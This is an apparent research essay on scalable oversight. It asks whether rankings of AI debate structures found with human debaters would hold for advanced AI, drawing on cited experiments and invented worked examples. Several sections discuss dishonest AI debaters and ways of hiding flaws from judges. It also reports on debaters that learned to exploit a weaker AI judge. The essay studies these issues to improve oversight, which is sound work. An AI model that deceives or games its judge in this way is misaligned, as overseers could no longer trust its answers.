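Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues are the only matched pair of studies in which AI debaters replaced people while the judges stayed human and the task stayed nearly the same. The pair is therefore a good test of whether changing the debaters changes the results, but the conditions the studies shared could explain much of why their results agree. In both studies, the judge could not see the text containing the decisive evidence, but debaters could prove that their quotations from it were genuine. A debater could therefore help the judge just by quoting a passage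 that a dishonest opponent had left out.

Another test by Khan and colleagues supports this explanation. AI judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote from the story than when they could also argue, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. Arguments helped the liar more than the honest side. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their human experiment, where quotations helped judges but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues also warn that, without verified quotations, a liar could invent another version of the story and the judge could not expose it.

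Kenton and colleagues also found that debate led on mathematics and logic questions that the judge could read in full, so hidden text cannot fully explain the lead. Those comparisons still used assigned wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues used neither hidden text nor assigned answers, and a critic still helped in three of five pairings. An opponent can apparently do more than supply missing quotations or compensate for an unfair baseline.

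But Elasky and colleagues tested a different protocol from Michael and colleagues, one in which the critic was free to agree with the proposer. No experiment described here tried that protocol with people as proposer and critic. The result therefore supports the general idea that independent criticism helps a judge, but it isn't a second case of a human ranking also holding for AI systems. Kenton and colleagues also had no human debaters on their new tasks, so there is no human result to compare with the AI one for mathematics, code and pictures.

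GPT-4 Turbo's advantage over the judge, like that of the human debaters, was that it had read the story. The honest side often lost because it chose poor quotations, and a careful human reader could have chosen better ones. Applying a ranking from student debaters to a system like this is a much smaller extrapolation than applying it to one that reasons far better than its judge.

Adding an opponent, as debate does to consultancy, changes what the judge can learn far more than reordering speeches does, so its effect should survive more changes of debater and task. Yet the ranking of debate and consultancy disappeared with the first AI debaters, and it reversed on hidden-text questions when the AI systems chose which answer to defend. A three-point lead for one debate structure over another, measured with human debaters, would be considerably less likely to survive such changes.

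## The objection that AI systems have unlike mixes of abilities

Which debate structure works best depends on how good the debaters are at one skill compared with another. AI systems more advanced than GPT-4 Turbo may be far better than people at some parts of debating and only slightly better, or even worse, at others, so they may have a mix of skills that no person has. The structure that ranks first in experiments with people may therefore not work best with AI.

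The objection does not show that rankings will reverse. They would reverse only if the AI systems' skills differed from ours in a way that hurt the leading structure enough to erase its lead. A different mix of skills could also increase that lead. But Barnes and colleagues were cautious about their own method for a similar reason. They wrote that even if a debate structure withstood the hardest questions and the most devious lies that people could devise, they might still be unsure whether it would work with superhuman debaters.

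The objection is about an agent's capability profile, which is how strong it is at each of several skills, as opposed to its overall level. Two students can have the same average mark even though one is good at algebra and the other at essays.

### How a ranking can depend on the profile

Suppose that two skills matter in a debate. Let h be a debater's skill at locating flaws in the other side's argument, and o the skill at obscuring flaws in one's own. Under structure A, debaters write long statements in whatever form they like. The honest side has room to explain a flaw, but the liar has room to hide one. Structure B allows only short statements, so both skills have less effect. Judge accuracy, in per cent, is

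A: 50 + 40h − 30o

B: 50 + 25h − 5o

The formulas and the numbers below are invented.

| Debaters | h | o | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.2 | 76% | 69% |
| Stronger AI, same proportions | 1.0 | 0.25 | 82.5% | 73.75% |
| AI with a different profile | 0.9 | 0.8 | 62% | 68.5% |

A's lead over B is 15h − 25o, so B overtakes A once o exceeds 0.6h. Multiplying both skills by the same number changes the size of the lead but not which structure is ahead. The ranking can reverse even when an AI system is better than people at both skills, as in the last row, where B is the better structure.

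Testing more skilled people would not reveal the danger if their skills kept the same proportions. Suppose o is always a quarter of h among people. A's lead is then 8.75h, which is 3.5 points for novices with h = 0.4 and 7 points for champions with h = 0.8. Experimenters would see the lead grow with skill and might expect it to be larger still with AI. They could not discover how badly A performs against skilled obscuring, because everyone good at obscuring flaws would be even better at finding them.

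The level of skill can matter too. If A's long statements also tired the judge and lowered accuracy by five points, A would lead by two points with people but trail by 1.5 points with debaters half as good at both skills. The profile alone decides the ranking in the original formulas only because both structures start from 50%. Accuracy in real structures is also unlikely to rise in a straight line with skill, so the example shows only that a reversal is possible.

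### How uneven AI systems are

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* gives an extreme example of a system with uneven abilities. AlphaGo Zero, which plays only the board game Go, beats the best human players and probably makes moves that they could not recognise as good. Language models have much broader abilities, but Cotra thought that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might know enough to give better health advice than strangers on social media and still fail to give it, because it had learned to imitate text from the internet. Some of a system's abilities may therefore stay hidden until developers find a way to draw them out.

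More recent models still have uneven abilities. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, models moved several places in the rankings when the task changed, and all the models that Elasky and colleagues tested were better at checking solutions than writing them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were better than champion debaters at changing people's views. Yet in the same experiments, some models consistently wrote more than the length they were told to write, and others wrote less. Some also made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

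These findings support the premise that AI systems have unusual mixes of skills. They do not compare skill at finding flaws with skill at hiding them, so they do not show whether current systems are on A's side of the crossing point or B's.

One reply is that language models learn from human writing and may therefore argue in human ways. Some evidence fits this. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims that persuaders made in each conversation. The number of claims explained about 90% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups of human persuaders, and about 90% of those between versions of AI. The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive largely because they did more of what persuasive people do. But a system that does much more of one thing still has a different mix of abilities from a person. The reply is also weaker for systems that developers train at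 length to win debates, since such training rewards whatever works on the judge, whether or not people argue that way.

### Tells and practised lies

A human liar may lose because of habits that an AI system would not have. In the single-pixel game, where two debaters argue over whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, the judge can expose a human liar by making both debaters list details of the picture quickly. An AI liar might invent a complete and consistent animal before the debate began, and then the list would not help the judge.

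Letting each debater reveal one pixel is a test that does not depend on such habits. If the liar says that a green pixel is brown, the honest debater can reveal that pixel and win. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater who leaves such a claim unchallenged in effect admits that it is true. The test works however fluent the liar is, provided that the lie implies a wrong colour somewhere. Rapid listing could easily do better than the pixel test with people and worse with AI debaters.

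Experimenters can remove some of these tells. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests showing judges a finished transcript, which hides the liar's voice, face and pauses, though other tells might remain.

However, readers of a finished transcript cannot ask questions. Irving and Askell tried a compromise in which one judge questioned the debaters and other people then judged the transcript. They call this far from perfect, since the others still read the first judge's questions. Tells therefore make it hard to measure the value of live questions. Questions may help a human judge partly because they catch a human liar unprepared, and that benefit would disappear with a system that could answer at once.

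The difference in how much practice people and AI systems get is harder to correct for. Someone who lies in a few experimental debates gets little practice at it, while an AI debater could practise lying in a vast number of games against itself. But the AI would also practise refuting lies, so training would raise both h and o and would not necessarily favour the liar.

The balance between the two skills might also shift during training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. In the invented example, a system with h = 0.9 and o = 0.3 gives 77% accuracy under A and 71% under B. If h fell to 0.4 while o stayed the same, accuracy would be 57% under A and 58.5% under B, so the ranking would reverse without any improvement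 in lying. Training against a pool of earlier opponents prevents such cycles only sometimes.

The rules of a debate also influence which skills the debaters develop. In an experiment, the same people can debate under structure A one day and structure B the next. Developers would probably train a separate AI system under each structure, and the two systems might develop different mixes of abilities. An experiment that uses the same people for both structures would not measure this effect. For example, if structure B requires short statements, it might look worse with people who are new to them but do better with a system trained only on them.

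### Persuasion, speed and length

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about a skill, persuasion, in which AI systems now exceed people. In text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, human or AI persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy questions. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid research time and earned bonuses for success.

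Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. A coaching tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place. The researchers also tested AI systems that were limited to about the same length and writing speed as a human debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
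|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |

The last column is in points on a 100-point agreement scale. Coaching raised the debaters' own effect by only 1.0 point, which was not significant, so training alone probably cannot give human stand-ins this part of the AI profile. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in these two studies. The highest was 9.9 points, against an average of 13.9 for unrestricted AI. Even an experiment limited to the most persuasive people would thus have no debater in the AI range, and anyone applying its ranking to AI would be extrapolating.

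The platform explains some of the gap, because people could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Debaters in other experiments may have more freedom. But speed does not seem to be the only difference. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. The reported gain from coaching implies that coached debaters made only about five, yet they were as persuasive as the restricted AI. People may persuade more with each claim while AI systems make more claims, in which case the two have different mixes of abilities even when they are equally persuasive.

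Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But nobody contradicted the persuader in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. In a debate, an opponent can point out a false claim that the judge would miss, and the honest side can use the same speed and volume as the liar. So superhuman persuasion doesn't have to favour the liar. It could still change the ranking of debate structures, because some rules reward volume and others penalise it.

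Judges of competitive debating penalise a team that leaves an opponent's argument unanswered, so teams benefit from making many arguments. Irving and colleagues want a different rule for AI debate, under which a debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments to win. Suppose the opponent has an independent 5% chance of being able to prove each of a liar's claims false. A liar who makes five claims gets caught 23% of the time, and one who makes 37 gets caught 85% of the time. If people make few claims and AI debaters make many, an experiment with people might find little benefit from this rule even if it were very valuable with AI debaters.

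The rule has a drawback that would also grow with the number of claims. An honest debater who makes 37 claims will probably get some wrong, and would have to make fewer claims or state their confidence in each. Irving and colleagues also warn that judges may find the rule unnatural. If an opponent refutes a debater's weak point, the judge may still believe that debater's convincing one.

Listeners responded to the number of claims in much the same way whoever was persuading them, which gives some support to the reply that the judge stays human. But even the coached debaters made far fewer than 37 claims per conversation. AI debaters could exploit some of the judge's weaknesses far more heavily than any person does, even though the weaknesses themselves may stay the same.

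Developers can also restrict what AI debaters do. When their arguments were limited to human length and speed, the AI systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6). This is the best evidence that a rule can bring an AI skill back into the human range. A judge who reads a finished transcript does not see how fast the debaters wrote, so the limit on length might account for most of the effect. But the experiment restricted length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects.

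A limit on length is easy to enforce because software can reject any message that is too long. Hackenburg and colleagues instead relied on instructions, and had to correct each model's target every day to reach the right average. If the first half of a model's messages averaged 61 words and the goal was 51, the target for the rest would be 41. A limit on style would be harder to enforce. Irving and Askell suggest restricting AI debaters to the styles that people are best at judging, but they do not know whether those styles are calm and factual or, unexpectedly, emotional. Even with a length limit, an AI system keeps the advantage of being able to write many drafts of a short statement and submit the most persuasive, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

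Short statements could also protect the judge from manipulation. Irving and colleagues think it unlikely that a single short sentence could talk a person into something dangerous, and the opponent could warn the judge before the next one. This protection matters little with human debaters, and Barnes and colleagues found that 250 characters were often too few to clear up an ambiguity. There could therefore be good reasons to use long statements in experiments with people and equally good reasons for developers to choose short ones for AI.

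### Copies of the same debater

Some rules are at a disadvantage in human experiments because people cannot copy themselves. In one of their expert debates, Irving and Askell let the debaters take back moves to produce the best possible transcript. The debate took many hours, and they dropped the option for the next one, mostly to save time. AI systems can easily return to a saved point in a debate and continue from there. If experimenters compared structures by accuracy per hour of work, they would probably reject a rule that is easy for AI systems to follow.

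Cross-examination, in which a debater questions earlier copies of the opponent, depends even more on copying. Suppose a lying debater has used a vague term, and a copy of that debater would explain it one way 70% of the time and another way 30%. If the opponent asks ten copies what the term means, there is a 97% chance that they will not all agree, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. A person asked the same question ten times will remember their first answer and repeat it.

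In the mathematical argument for cross-examination, the honest debater can predict what the liar will say because the two are copies with the same knowledge. Human debaters can only approximate this by communicating in good faith, so a disappointing result with people would be weak evidence against cross-examination with AI.

Some debate rules have no human version. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute in front of the judge. Experiments with people cannot rank this rule, so a ranking based on them could hold perfectly for AI and still leave out the best scheme.

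Irving and colleagues note that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. They would avoid this by using the same network for both sides, which makes the debaters equally skilled. Experimenters can only roughly match the skill of human debaters, so a debate structure that protects the weaker one, for example by giving both sides plenty of time to reply, may do better with people than with two copies of one system.

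However, two copies of an AI system may make the same mistakes. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is honest, and therefore to accept any claim both debaters agree on. Suppose each debater is wrong about 10% of the background facts. Two people who err independently would both be wrong about only 1%, but two identical systems might both be wrong about nearly 10%. The rule saves the judge a lot of checking and could rank highly in an experiment with two independent experts, but with two copies it could let through almost ten times as many errors that neither debater had noticed.

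The true difference is probably smaller. Experts who learned from the same textbooks also share some errors, and copies that argue for opposite answers have reason to examine different facts. Barnes and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Developers could reduce the overlap by having two different AI systems debate each other, but the debaters would no longer be equally strong, and neither could reliably predict the other's answers under cross-examination.

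## Measured rankings that hold or reverse as capability changes

An unusual mix of abilities could reverse a ranking of debate structures, but that possibility does not show how often rankings reverse in practice. None of the experiments described here ranked several debate structures with human debaters and then again with far more capable AI systems. The closest evidence is a comparison of debate with a rival protocol, using judges of different strength. There are more cases in machine learning, where researchers often rank the same competitors under two sets of conditions.

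### Advisers who may change their minds

In most debate experiments, each side has to keep defending its answer even if the other side has the better case. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested an alternative adapted from the techniques of human mediators. Two AI advisers first answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict and states who has the stronger argument on each. Each adviser then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports low, medium or high confidence. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. The exchange ends when the advisers agree or after five rounds. A weaker judge then reads their final positions and picks an answer.

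Jiang and colleagues took difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They used two pairs of advisers and kept the 620 questions on which exactly one adviser in a pair was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, which answered about 20% of these questions correctly without help. In the debate condition, the advisers had to defend their original answers for five rounds. In another condition, the judge read arguments from two advisers who never saw each other's work.

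| Advisers | Better adviser alone | Two independent advisers | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. The 95% interval around its lead excluded zero in eight of those 10, and neither of debate's two wins was significant. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a subset of the questions where each adviser was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution led in 11 of 12 combinations, so its advantage does not seem to depend on one adviser being stronger.

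Debate also did badly in absolute terms. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have matched debate's average. When GPT-4o mini judged debates, it was right 64% to 69% of the time on GPQA but only 33% to 35% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the hardest questions it usually chose the wrong side, as Irving and Askell feared might happen with judges below some threshold of ability.

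Jiang and colleagues write that protocols in which the advisers interact generally do better than independent advice, but in their results debate did worse than two independent advisers in 8 of the 12 combinations. Disagreement resolution beat independent advice by 13 points with one pair of advisers and did about 3 points worse with the other. The smaller gap may be due to chance, but the advisers' habits probably mattered. GPT-4o adopted the other adviser's answer in 86% of its moves, and more than a third of its moves were from a right answer to a wrong one.

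The judge had little influence on the outcome of disagreement resolution. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. About 40% of the answers that GPT-4o and Claude agreed on were wrong, but the judge rejected only two. Disagreement resolution was thus close to the hypothetical OpenTrust protocol, in which the judge believes whatever the AI system answers. Its accuracy therefore mostly measures how often the advisers persuade each other of the truth. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude did so less than 40% of the time, although Claude's original answer was right on 64% of the questions.

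The ranking may therefore depend on whether the advisers are honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers generally follow their instructions, and they consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable to a dishonest adviser. But a liar who never concedes could do more damage in disagreement resolution, where the honest adviser is free to change sides. Suppose the judge decides 60% of disputes correctly and accepts every agreement, and the honest adviser concedes to the liar 30% of the time. Debate would be 60% accurate, because the honest adviser has to keep arguing, while disagreement resolution would be only 0.7 × 60% = 42% accurate. An experiment with cooperative advisers could make disagreement resolution look better than it would be with deceptive ones.

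### Weak and strong judges

Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge to see whether the judge's strength affects the ranking. Disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. The researchers suggest that a strong judge can extract useful evidence from a complex dispute, whereas a weak judge can more easily check an agreement.

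The ranking of debate and disagreement resolution may reverse when the debaters reason much better than the judge. People who play the debaters reason about as well as the judge, while advanced AI systems would reason much better. An experiment with people could therefore favour debate even if disagreement resolution would work better with AI.

However, the evidence for this is thin. All the judges were AI systems, and the test used only the questions for GPT-4o and Claude. Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges separately within each collection, by how many questions they got right without help, so the "weakest judges" are not a single model. If the verdicts were independent, each group's average would have a margin of error of roughly 7 points, enough to leave the direction of all three differences uncertain. Using the same questions for both protocols would narrow that margin somewhat.

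Unaided accuracy also seems to be a poor guide to how well a model judges debates. On GPQA, GPT-4o mini answered 31 of 126 questions correctly without help and Gemma answered 33, but disagreement resolution's lead was 3.6 points with GPT-4o mini and 15.9 with Gemma. If weaker judges benefited more from disagreement resolution, its lead should have been slightly larger with GPT-4o mini. On the GPQA questions for the other pair of advisers, both judges were right 22.8% of the time without help, but the lead was 8.0 points with GPT-4o mini and 27.5 with Gemma.

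Jiang and colleagues also offer a theorem, which holds that disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is weak enough. It makes three main assumptions:

- A judge with no ability of their own picks at random between two competing answers.
- Judges almost always accept an answer that both advisers support.
- The advisers are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, and they choose the answer they think more likely.

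Under debate, a judge with no ability is right about half the time. Under disagreement resolution, the advisers can settle the question before the judge has to choose, so the same judge is right more often if the advisers usually settle on the truth.

In the proof, β measures calibration. It is the average squared difference between an adviser's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the adviser is right and 0 if not. Each time an adviser chooses wrongly, the squared difference is at least 1/4, so its error rate is at most 4β. Both advisers are therefore right at least 1 − 8β of the time. Leaving aside the small chance that the judge rejects an agreement, this guarantees accuracy of at least one half only if β is 1/16 or less.

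Jiang and colleagues' calibration scores are all higher than this, from 0.068 to 0.549. The scores could not have been lower than 1/16, because high confidence counted as a probability of 75%, so an adviser who was always right and always highly confident would have scored (1 − 0.75)² = 1/16. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the lead they observed, although disagreement resolution can still win when the condition fails. The theorem also does not imply that debate wins with strong judges, so the only evidence for that half of the crossover is the small experiment.

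### A wider gap between judge and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined how debate changes as the judge or the debaters become more capable. They tested 13 language models and took each model's general ability from its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The debates lasted three rounds and covered 20 questions from each of four collections. The judge could not see any source text that the debaters had. Engels and colleagues then gave each model a rating J as a judge and a rating D as a debater, fitted so that

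probability that the judge is right = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

A judge whose rating equals the debaters' is right half the time, and one rated 200 points higher is right 76% of the time.

On three of the four collections, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed about the same. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues expected debater ratings to be flat because greater skill can help both the honest and the dishonest side of a debate.

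This is encouraging for applying results from human debaters to AI. If stronger debaters leave the judge's accuracy unchanged, even absolute results might carry over. Like the earlier studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, this one did not find that stronger debaters generally made judges less accurate. But 20 questions per collection are too few to detect small changes. The experiment used only one set of debate rules, so it cannot show whether a ranking of structures would hold.

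Engels and colleagues also estimate how often oversight by debate would succeed when the overseen system is rated 400 points above the first judge in general ability. Oversight can take several steps, with each system that passes judging a stronger one, and every step has to succeed. They estimate a 51.7% success rate, extrapolating from the fitted lines because the 13 models' ratings spanned only 274 points.

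The estimate is also of little use for predicting how human judges will do. If the debaters' ratings stay flat, the low success rate must come mostly from the judge's weakness. But the gap between people and AI will widen because AI improves, not because people become worse judges. Jiang and colleagues' test has the same limitation, because they varied the judge and kept the advisers the same. A weaker judge and stronger debaters both widen the gap, but they may affect a ranking differently.

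### Image classifiers on new tests

The clearest cases of rankings that held come from older work on image classifiers. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test in 2019, and accuracy fell but the order of the programs hardly changed. They actually made three versions from the same pool of photographs, which differed in how readily online workers had agreed that a photograph showed the object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on one version, 3.2 points below on the second and 2.1 points above on the third.

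That 14-point spread was about as wide as the range of scores among nearly all the neural networks in the study. On each version, however, the new scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. A detail of how the researchers chose the photographs had a large effect on absolute accuracy but not on the ranking. Irving and Askell hoped to find this pattern with debate structures.

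Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a pattern could arise, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each program has a single level of skill, s, and each picture has a level of difficulty. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a program's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Take two programs with skills of 1 and 0.5, and let σ be 1. If μ is 0, they are right 76% and 64% of the time. If the pictures become harder and μ rises to 1, they are right 50% and 36% of the time. No change in μ or σ can reverse their order, because the program with more skill always has the higher accuracy.

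This guarantee holds only for a single skill, so it does not extend to debaters with different capability profiles. The programs in the study may also have been unusually alike, since Recht and colleagues noticed that the neural networks made many of the same errors on CIFAR-10, the smaller of their two image collections.

Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) took six learning methods that had each raised accuracy on ImageNet and trained them on a different image collection, ImageNot. Accuracy was much lower, but the methods brought similar improvements and ranked in the same order. This matches debate more closely than rebuilding only the test does, because developers would also have to train AI debaters afresh under each debate structure. But all six methods were for training image classifiers, whereas human debaters and AI systems acquire their skills very differently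 from each other.

Other image studies found less stable rankings. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the ImageNet test pictures. Old and new scores matched closely for the less accurate half of the programs, but less closely for the better half. By the new labels, several programs were more accurate than the original labels had been. Such programs could lose points on the old labels for correct answers, so the old labels could no longer reliably rank them. Debate experiments could have the same problem if AI debaters come to understand the questions better than whoever wrote the answer key.

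*LOVM* (2023) compared models that link images with text and found that ranking them by ImageNet accuracy missed how their order changed across datasets, which included unusual kinds of images and tasks other than classification. This fits the idea that rankings are more likely to hold when the new task resembles the old one.

Some apparent reversals are only noise. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) ranked 16 image–text models by three measures of how well they retained their performance when the test changed. Switching from one measure to another reversed the order of 20 to 39 of the 120 pairs, but only one to four of those reversals were too large for sampling error to explain. Switching from the models' original scores to their retention produced 6 to 11 clear reversals between models from different families, probably because doing well on a test and coping with a change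 to it are different abilities.

Apart from ImageNot, these studies kept the competing programs the same and changed the test or the measure. The equivalent for debate would be to keep the same debaters and ask new questions or score the answers differently. The results are therefore more relevant to whether a ranking would hold for new questions than for new debaters.

### Choices made with small models

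The change from small language models to large ones is a better comparison for the change from people to advanced AI. Developers test designs on small models because large ones are expensive to train, and they need the best design at the small size to remain the best at the large one. Similarly, if researchers choose a debate structure by testing it with people, they need the best structure for people to remain the best for advanced AI.

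*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, which are ways of arranging the parts of a neural network, and found that the best one could change with the size of the model. Choosing an architecture is a little like choosing a debate structure, since both determine how a system can use its abilities. The design that performs best at one size may be worse than others at using additional capacity.

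Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often such choices hold. They prepared 25 data recipes, or selections of text for training a language model. They trained models of 14 sizes on each recipe, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They ran each combination three times with different random starting points, for 1,050 models in all, though most of the repeat runs at smaller sizes ended early. They then checked, for every pair of recipes, whether the one that did better with a small model also did better with the largest.

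The ranking of 25 recipes on models with 150 million parameters picked the better recipe for large models in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The ranking was useful despite its errors because each small model took about 2% as much computation to train as a large one.

The success rate varied with the test. The order on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, could be predicted from very small models. On BoolQ, predictions were hardly better than chance until Magnusson and colleagues used partly trained versions of the largest models. Predictions worked best when the recipes differed widely in performance and repeated runs gave similar results. Even at the largest size, the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe could reach two percentage points. Some of the 20% of predictions that were wrong may therefore involve near ties that no experiment could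 have ordered reliably.

The predictions also depended on how the small models were scored. On two coding tests, the small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to predict anything. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that each small model gave to the correct answer, they predicted the order of the large models' accuracy in about 80% of pairs. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests, where predictions of accuracy stayed close to chance.

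Magnusson and colleagues tested whether extending trends improves predictions, using eight methods that fitted a curve to each recipe's results at several sizes and extended it to the largest. For the same amount of computation, none predicted better than the ranking at a single small size. The curves often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues could not easily tell real crossings from noise. Human debate experiments could also be used to extend a trend, such as a lead that shrinks as debaters become more skilled. This would probably be even less reliable, because these experiments have far fewer data points and the trend would have to be extended further to reach advanced AI.

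Experiments with people would be well worth running if they also identified the better of two debate structures 80% of the time, but the real rate is probably lower. The small and large models in *DataDecide* were the same kind of system, trained in the same way on the same text, while AI debaters differ from people in much more than overall ability. The largest of those models was also tiny by the standards of 2026, so the study does not show how often rankings would hold after a much greater increase in capability.

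## Ways to make a ranking more likely to hold for advanced AI

The number of correct verdicts in a debate experiment depends on the human debaters' skills, which advanced AI may not share. A ranking of debate structures is more likely to hold for advanced AI if it is based on evidence that depends less on who is debating, such as what the rules allow or how human judges behave.

### Tricks that people have found

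Experiments with people give stronger grounds for rejecting a debate structure than for approving one. If a human liar reliably wins under structure B by switching between two meanings of a word, an advanced AI debater could almost certainly use the same trick, because it could write everything the person wrote. If people look for a trick against structure A and find none, that shows much less, because an AI might think of one they missed.

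Irving and Askell also trust failures more than successes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they write that they worry most about an experiment that makes a scheme appear to work when it does not. An early failure would at least leave time to switch to another scheme or to slow dangerous development through policy.

But the honest debater would also become more capable and might learn to defeat the trick. How likely that is depends on why the trick worked. In nearly half of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had left out helpful evidence. A more careful debater might have included it, so failures like these could disappear with AI debaters.

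A failure should carry over to advanced AI if it comes from limits on how much the judge can read, because more skilled debaters help less with that problem. Barnes and colleagues describe a long computation whose intermediate states are too large to write out in a debate, so both sides can only describe them vaguely. The dishonest debater can then interpret each description to suit the step under attack, and the honest debater cannot locate the error with any practical number of questions. A failure should also carry over if the judge keeps believing a false claim after a clear refutation, because the judge will still be a person.

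Greater skill helps both the honest and the dishonest debater when arguments are obfuscated. The number of claims in Barnes and Christiano's construction doubles each round, so an honest debater who can check 100 times as many claims can handle only six or seven more rounds. A dishonest debater who can sustain the argument for seven more rounds cancels that improvement.

Experimenters could learn more about why a liar won a debate by replaying it. They would explain the trick to the honest debater, point out the error and allow time to prepare. If the judge still sides with the liar, a more skilled honest debater probably would not help either. If the honest debater now wins, they originally lost because they lacked skill or knowledge, and experimenters would have to ask whether an AI debater would have what the person lacked.

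A trick that defeats alignment scheme B supports ranking scheme A above B only if the trick fails under A. Experimenters should therefore have the same dishonest participant try the trick under both schemes. Otherwise A might seem better just because nobody has attacked it yet.

### Trends across levels of skill

Experimenters can also compare two structures at several levels of debating skill and see whether one's lead over the other grows or shrinks as skill increases. Matching novices with novices and champions with champions can give misleading results if people who are better at hiding flaws are also better at finding them. Pairing debaters of unequal skill avoids this problem.

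In the invented formulas used earlier, A leads B by 15h − 25o points, where h is the honest debater's skill at finding flaws and o is the liar's skill at hiding them. Let h be 0.4 for a weak honest debater and 0.8 for a strong one, and o be 0.1 for a weak liar and 0.2 for a strong one.

| Honest debater | Liar | A's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 3.5 |
| Strong | Strong | 7.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 9.5 |
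| Weak | Strong | 1.0 |

An experiment with only the evenly matched pairs would show A's lead doubling as skill rises. The uneven pairs show that a better liar always reduces that lead by 2.5 points, so A might lose its lead with AI systems that are unusually good at hiding flaws.

Such an experiment would be expensive, because detecting a 2.5-point change in the lead would take about 9,700 verdicts in each of four groups. Researchers using human debaters could therefore detect only much larger changes. A shrinking lead is a useful warning, but if the lead grows, that is weak evidence that it will keep growing.

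### Searching for the best lie

A ranking of debate structures should hold when both debaters play as well as possible, so experimenters have to look for the best dishonest strategy under each structure, not just a typical one.

When a debate structure seemed to work, Barnes and colleagues planned to have people outside the team attack it too, and to offer a bounty for breaking it. The team let the dishonest debater choose which disputed point to pursue next when the rules did not settle it. A structure that still works under these conditions is less likely to owe its success to the dishonest debater's bad luck.

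Experimenters could use a bounty to rank structures only if they offered the same prize and allowed the same time for each one. They should reward honest debaters too, since the ranking under best play depends on both sides. If 50 independent attempts to break a structure all fail, experimenters can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 6% of the time, but they would not know how often a different kind of attacker would succeed.

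*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists "exploration guarantees" among the things debate needs to work, along with good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Training has to explore enough strategies that no better lie goes undiscovered. A bounty can't guarantee that, but AI training can search far more strategies than people can. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Researchers could test such exploits on human judges to see whether they fool people too.

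### Proofs about ideal players

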